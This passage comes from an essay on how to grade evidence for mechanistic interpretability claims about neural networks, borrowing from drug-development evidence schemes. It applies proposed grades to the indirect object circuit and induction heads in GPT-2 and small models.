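Lin and Liu also found that 19 of the 30 papers under a strict rule, and 26 under a looser one, offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, without explaining why the score would identify a mechanism. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time about how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state assumptions unclearly, but abstracts may be too short to tell.

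They propose a disclosure rule, borrowed from econometrics, with five requirements:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association
- if it is causal, name the identification strategy
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
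- discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail

For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The original paper tested the first without calling it an identification assumption, and reported that the circuit was incomplete. Counting section headings is therefore a poor way to tell whether researchers examined their assumptions. The rule might have helped more with dormant routes, which Makelov and colleagues described about a year later.

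### Existing grading schemes

In 1965, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose–response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*. GRADE, a 2004 system for rating clinical evidence, has four levels of certainty, from very low to high. Reviewers lower the rating if studies disagree, give imprecise estimates, address the question only indirectly or seem to be a biased selection.

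Researchers deciding whether to test a drug in people for the first time have to combine evidence from very different kinds of experiment, as interpretability researchers do. *Preclinical assessment for translation to humans* (Kimmelman, Bodilly Kane and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this decision called PATH. Reviewers divide the argument for a drug into nine mechanistic steps between giving the drug and helping the patient. They rate the evidence for each step and then the strength of the whole chain.

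The Mechanistic Validity framework has five tiers for claims about neural networks.

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The component also reproduces the behaviour by itself, and ablating it affects other behaviours much less |
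| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the finding holds on new kinds of prompts or in another model size |
| Validated within scope | Researchers know what every component does, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

Two further verdicts are not part of this ranking. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits a rival equally well, and disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts the claim.

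The framework assesses five types of validity, including whether the measurements are reliable and whether the interpretation fits the evidence. If $t_i$ is the highest tier that type $i$ allows, the claim's tier is

$$t = \min(t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4, t_5)$$

Under this weakest-link rule, an impressive ablation result cannot compensate for an unreliable measurement. But the whole chain can be less likely to hold than its weakest step. If a claim requires nine independent steps to be true, each with a probability of 90%, the minimum is 90%, but the probability that all nine are true is only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$. PATH's separate rating of the whole chain can account for this.

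Grading schemes in medicine mostly lack calibration too. Straccia, Azilagbetor and colleagues (2026), in *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making*, reviewed 19 instruments, including PATH and a version of GRADE for animal studies. Few had explicit comparisons with later results in people. Straccia and colleagues also warn against false precision, as when an instrument combines ratings from 1 to 5 into a total such as 4.14. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single score because two circuits could have the same score but very different gaps in their evidence.

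Even a grade expressed in words can be passed between teams without its conditions. In an example from Straccia and colleagues, one team judges an animal model suitable for a particular purpose despite weak data on how it responds to drugs. A later team sees only the rating and treats the model as suitable in general. An interpretability grade could mislead in the same way if readers saw "triangulated" without the prompts and models it covers.

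### Lessons from drug targets

Drawing on drug development, researchers could rank evidence by where they intervened, how confidently they can attribute the effect to the named target, and how close the measured outcome is to the one that matters.

Genetic variants act in people, whereas results from a mouse experiment have to be extrapolated to people. Nobody knows how much this difference explains the success of genetic evidence. In interpretability, the equivalent of evidence from people is an experiment on the network that the claim is about. A circuit found in a small model is indirect evidence about a large one, just as a knockout in one cell line is indirect evidence about a patient's tumour.

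There is better evidence for ranking by confidence in the target. Genetic evidence predicts approval better when the responsible gene is more certain, and the MELK inhibitor OTS167 shows how a drug's effect can come from something other than its intended target. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from language models, in which ablating five attention heads in a Qwen model damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and a classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads.

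Quirke tested whether these heads tell the model which operation to perform by copying their state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied state came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The copied state had changed the context in general, and there was no sign that it carried "add" in particular. Without the control, the first increase would have looked like a successful transfer.

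HDL cholesterol shows the risk of relying on an outcome that is only loosely connected to what matters. In a language model, a small change in log-probability may leave the answer unchanged, so Quirke counted a transfer only if the model's ranking of the answers changed. Straccia and colleagues found that the 19 instruments have similar requirements: the experimental system should resemble the human disease, reference drugs should have their known effects, and the outcomes should be clinically meaningful. These similarities show agreement among experts, but they are not evidence that the requirements improve predictions.

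Effect size alone is a poor basis for ranking evidence. The size of a genetic effect made no detectable difference to clinical success. In GPT-2 small, patching along a dormant direction removed almost half of a logit difference, even though patching the whole component removed none. An effect has to exceed those in the controls, and its size indicates how much of the behaviour the named mechanism might explain. But once an effect exceeds the controls, a larger one doesn't make that mechanism more likely to be the right one.

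### The proposed grades

The table turns these lessons into grades, from weakest to strongest, except that *controllable* and *necessary* are at the same level.

| Grade | Minimum evidence | Permitted wording | Drug-development counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | A probe or feature predicts the property on new inputs, including some where rival labels differ, and does better than on a network with random weights | "X is decodable from this layer on these inputs" | Patients have more of the protein |
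| Controllable | Steering changes the behaviour more than many equally disruptive random directions do, at strengths that leave other behaviours intact | "Adding this direction makes the model do more of X" | A compound works in cells or animals, perhaps through another target |
| Necessary | Ablation damages the behaviour more than ablating any of at least 19 matched random sets, and damages related behaviours less | "The model needs this component for X on these prompts, under this ablation" | Cells without the gene stop growing |
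| Mediating under natural values | Swaps between real inputs, in both directions, change the answer as predicted, and matched control swaps don't | "This component carries information about X that the model uses on these prompts" | People who inherit a variant that alters the protein have a different risk of disease |
| Replicated by independent methods | Methods with different weaknesses agree, on new prompts and in each kind of model that the claim covers | "Several methods agree that this component does X in these models" | Inherited variants, knockouts and selective drugs all support the target |
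| Predictive of new outcomes | A prediction fixed in advance comes true in a new situation where rival explanations predict something else | "This account correctly predicted the effect of a new intervention" | The drug helps patients in a phase III trial |

This ordering is an uncalibrated proposal. Medical data support giving more weight to evidence that identifies the target confidently, but nobody has shown that interpretability claims with higher grades hold up more often. A study of which claims hold up might show that one grade adds nothing or that two should be swapped.

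The grades also require different kinds of evidence. Replicating an ablation result in ten models makes it more reliable, but it still shows only that the component is necessary, not what it does. A component can predict a model's behavior without causing it, as some attention heads did in the parentheses experiment. Only claims that already have causal evidence should therefore qualify for the last two grades. The final grade is stricter than drug approval, because a drug can be approved even if it works through an unintended target.

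Few claims about language models would reach the final grade. The example in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* is a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers explained its weights as a method based on periodic waves and correctly predicted that the model's confidence would also vary periodically.

The permitted wording should state the claim's scope. Dhawan recommends specifying the model family, the intervention, how the researcher represented the circuit, and the trained version of the model. For example, "The model needs this component" would become "GPT-2 small needs these attention heads on these templates, as tested by replacing their activations with their average output", which another researcher can test.

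Several weak results don't automatically earn a higher grade when combined. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined whether models' explanations of their decisions draw on a cue that had influenced those decisions. Using three methods, it found that a few components accounted for most of an effect, that patching in activations from the decision changed the explanation, and that a linear model could predict the cue almost perfectly from one direction. But in the main analysis of three models, none of the methods yielded evidence, compared with its control, that the explanation was causally sensitive to the cue. The patch, for example, could have a large general effect on the explanation and a much smaller one specific to the cue. Even together, the three positive results were compatible with an explanation that made no use of the cue.

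A negative result should lower a grade only if the experiment could have detected the effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked whether its steering method could change a model's answer at the point where the model gives it. The method changed none of 400 answers. Because it failed this check, the paper drew no causal conclusion in either direction, even though zero out of 400 would normally put the true rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. A software error can also make a negative result uninformative. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one steering test gave an effect of exactly zero because the code had pushed a feature in the wrong direction. Drug developers guard against such failures by testing a reference drug alongside the new one.

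### Whether steering and ablation can be ordered

Neither a steering result nor an ablation result implies the other, though ablation may seem stronger because it tests what the network already relies on. In the two-node network from the first section, either $A$ or $B$ can produce the output. Setting $A$ to 1 turns the output on, which shows that $A$ can control it, but removing $A$ alone changes nothing, so $A$ is not necessary.

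The reverse is also possible. Suppose the input $x$ is 1 or −1 and a component $g$, which is always 1, works as a gate:

$$y = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } g > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ablating $g$ to zero removes the answer, so $g$ is necessary. But no value of $g$ can turn an answer of 1 into −1, so steering $g$ can't control which answer the network gives.

The available experiments don't settle which result is more informative. Quirke found necessary heads whose states didn't transfer an operation. In another test, on expressions such as $(a + b) \times c$, a direction that clearly separated addition from subtraction failed to steer Qwen's answers. However, that direction came from the residual stream, not the ablated heads, so the test didn't directly compare steering with ablation. Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task,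 and doesn't claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

The case for placing *controllable* above *associated* is stronger. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that during training, representations become readable before they become causal. It tested causality by adding the probe's own direction at a single place in the network. This choice might explain part of the delay, since probe directions often steer much worse than mean differences do.

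For these reasons, *controllable* and *necessary* share a level, and which is more useful depends on the goal. An engineer needs a controllable component to change a behaviour, but a necessary one to disable the behaviour by removing the component. A component that passes both tests is a better candidate for a mechanism than one that passes either alone, though researchers can still learn more about what it contributes from swaps between real inputs. If the network has backups for a mediating component, researchers should run the swaps on the component and its backups together.

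### Grading the indirect object circuit

The Mechanistic Validity framework rates the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit as causally suggestive and close to the next tier. Its *Case Study: IOI Circuit* lists several gaps in the evidence: nobody had systematically tested whether ablating the circuit also damages other tasks, the circuit's faithfulness score had no confidence interval, and other sets of heads could be about equally faithful.

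Two figures in the case study need correcting. It gives 87% both as the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active and as the share lost when the circuit is ablated. The original experiment measured only the first. The case study also reports that removing one name mover lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with the original finding that removing *all* the name movers lowered it by 5%, or about 0.18. The evidence for necessity is therefore weaker than the case study suggests.

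The circuit also combines several claims, which deserve different grades.

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in the residual stream carries the position of the repeated name | Mediating under natural values | The swaps used template prompts and a direction trained to have a large effect |
| The name movers are needed to produce the remaining name | Necessary only if other heads can't compensate | Removing the name movers alone has little effect |
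| These 26 heads are *the* mechanism | None | The circuit is incomplete, and other circuits can do about as well |

Repeating both names caused the network to make errors, as predicted, but this doesn't raise the third claim's grade. Any account in which the network detects repeated names predicts the same errors, regardless of which heads detect them.

### Grading induction heads

An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again. The head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit. In the standard account, it finds B using the output of a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was.

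Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study: Induction Heads* rates the induction-head claim as triangulated. It cites attention patterns, the structure of the heads' weights, and ablations that impair copying but have little effect on text without repetition. The heads also appear abruptly during training and occur in several model families. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so it is reasonable to grade the general claim that such heads exist and help copy repeated text as *replicated by independent methods*.

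More ambitious claims get lower grades. The case study describes a mechanism of exactly two components with no redundancy and says that experiments have confirmed every link from input to output. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a similar account in a small model. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this shouldn't matter. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out. The simple account explained only 35% of the loss (prediction error), while a slightly more general one explained 89%. The heads also used information from paths other than the previous-token heads and the initial token representations. The two-head path may still mediate part of the behaviour, but it isn't the complete mechanism even in this small model.

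Another common claim is that induction heads drive most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed this in 2022. According to an online summary of the paper, the evidence is causal for small models with only attention layers but mainly correlational for large ones. On that evidence, the claim about large models rates only as *associated*.

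*Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a behavioural definition of these heads from a mechanistic one. The behavioural definition is based on whether a head attends to the right place and promotes the right token on random sequences of repeated tokens. A head could pass this test without using the two-head mechanism, so finding behavioural induction heads in ten model families would not replicate the mechanism in those families.

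Applying the framework's rules strictly would change both verdicts. A claim must fully meet every requirement of a tier to qualify for it. *Mechanistically supported* requires researchers to compare the reported measure with a published reference point. In the case study, induction heads only partly meet this requirement, so they should be graded *causally suggestive*, two tiers below their actual verdict. For the indirect object circuit, according to the case study, nobody has reported the reliability of the faithfulness score. If missing evidence counts as unreliable measurement, the weakest-link rule puts the circuit in the lowest tier. Any grading scheme needs a rule for missing evidence, or two people can apply it correctly and reach different grades.

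### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Interventions on networks are exact and easy to run. This justifies a higher standard for the *controllable*, *necessary* and *mediating* grades, including dozens of random controls that would be impractical in patients. But running more tests also produces more chance findings. If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small mattered for a behaviour, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would give about seven positive results on average.

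Researchers also have full access to the network. They can record every activation and rerun the same input, which mainly helps with the *mediating* grade. However, this doesn't guarantee that a manageable number of experiments will settle a claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines which claims about mechanisms finite experiments can certify, and finds that the cost of a circuit claim grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold:

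$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose a circuit has to recover 85% of a behaviour, and $\delta$ is the gap between that threshold and what the circuit actually recovers. Certifying the claim takes about 25 times as many experiments if the circuit recovers 86% ($\delta$ of one percentage point) as it does if the circuit recovers 90% ($\delta$ of five points). Full access to a model also doesn't give researchers the right concepts for describing it, since a sparse autoencoder's features can depend on the size of its dictionary. This affects every grade, because all of them require researchers to say what a component represents or does.

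A third difference is the small number of models. A phase III trial may include thousands of patients, while an interpretability study may cover one to three models. Thousands of prompts don't solve this problem for a claim about models in general, because they are like repeated measurements of the same patient. If all $k$ models in a random sample show an effect, the lower 95% confidence limit for the share of all models that would show it is

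$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

For three models this is 37%, and for ten it is 74%. Real samples are worse than random ones, because researchers choose models that are available and easy to study, and many models have similar designs and training data. This mainly affects the *replicated* and *predictive* grades. Claims limited to a single named model avoid the problem, but may lose their practical value when a new version replaces that model.

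Interpretability also has no register of failures. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes negative results and replications scattered across blog posts, social media, chat servers and private messages. Suppose ten teams independently test a false claim, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one gets a positive result is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. If only teams with positive results publish, readers won't see the tests that failed.

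This affects the *replicated* and *predictive* grades most, since both depend on knowing how many attempts failed. Medicine's records are incomplete too. Straccia and colleagues note that ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 560,000 trials, not all of which have publicly reported results. With registration, others can at least see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results and revise them at any time. In their example, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results incomparable. The platform would make such conflicts easier to find, but it would not reveal failures that nobody posts unless researchers also registered their claims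 and planned tests before running them.
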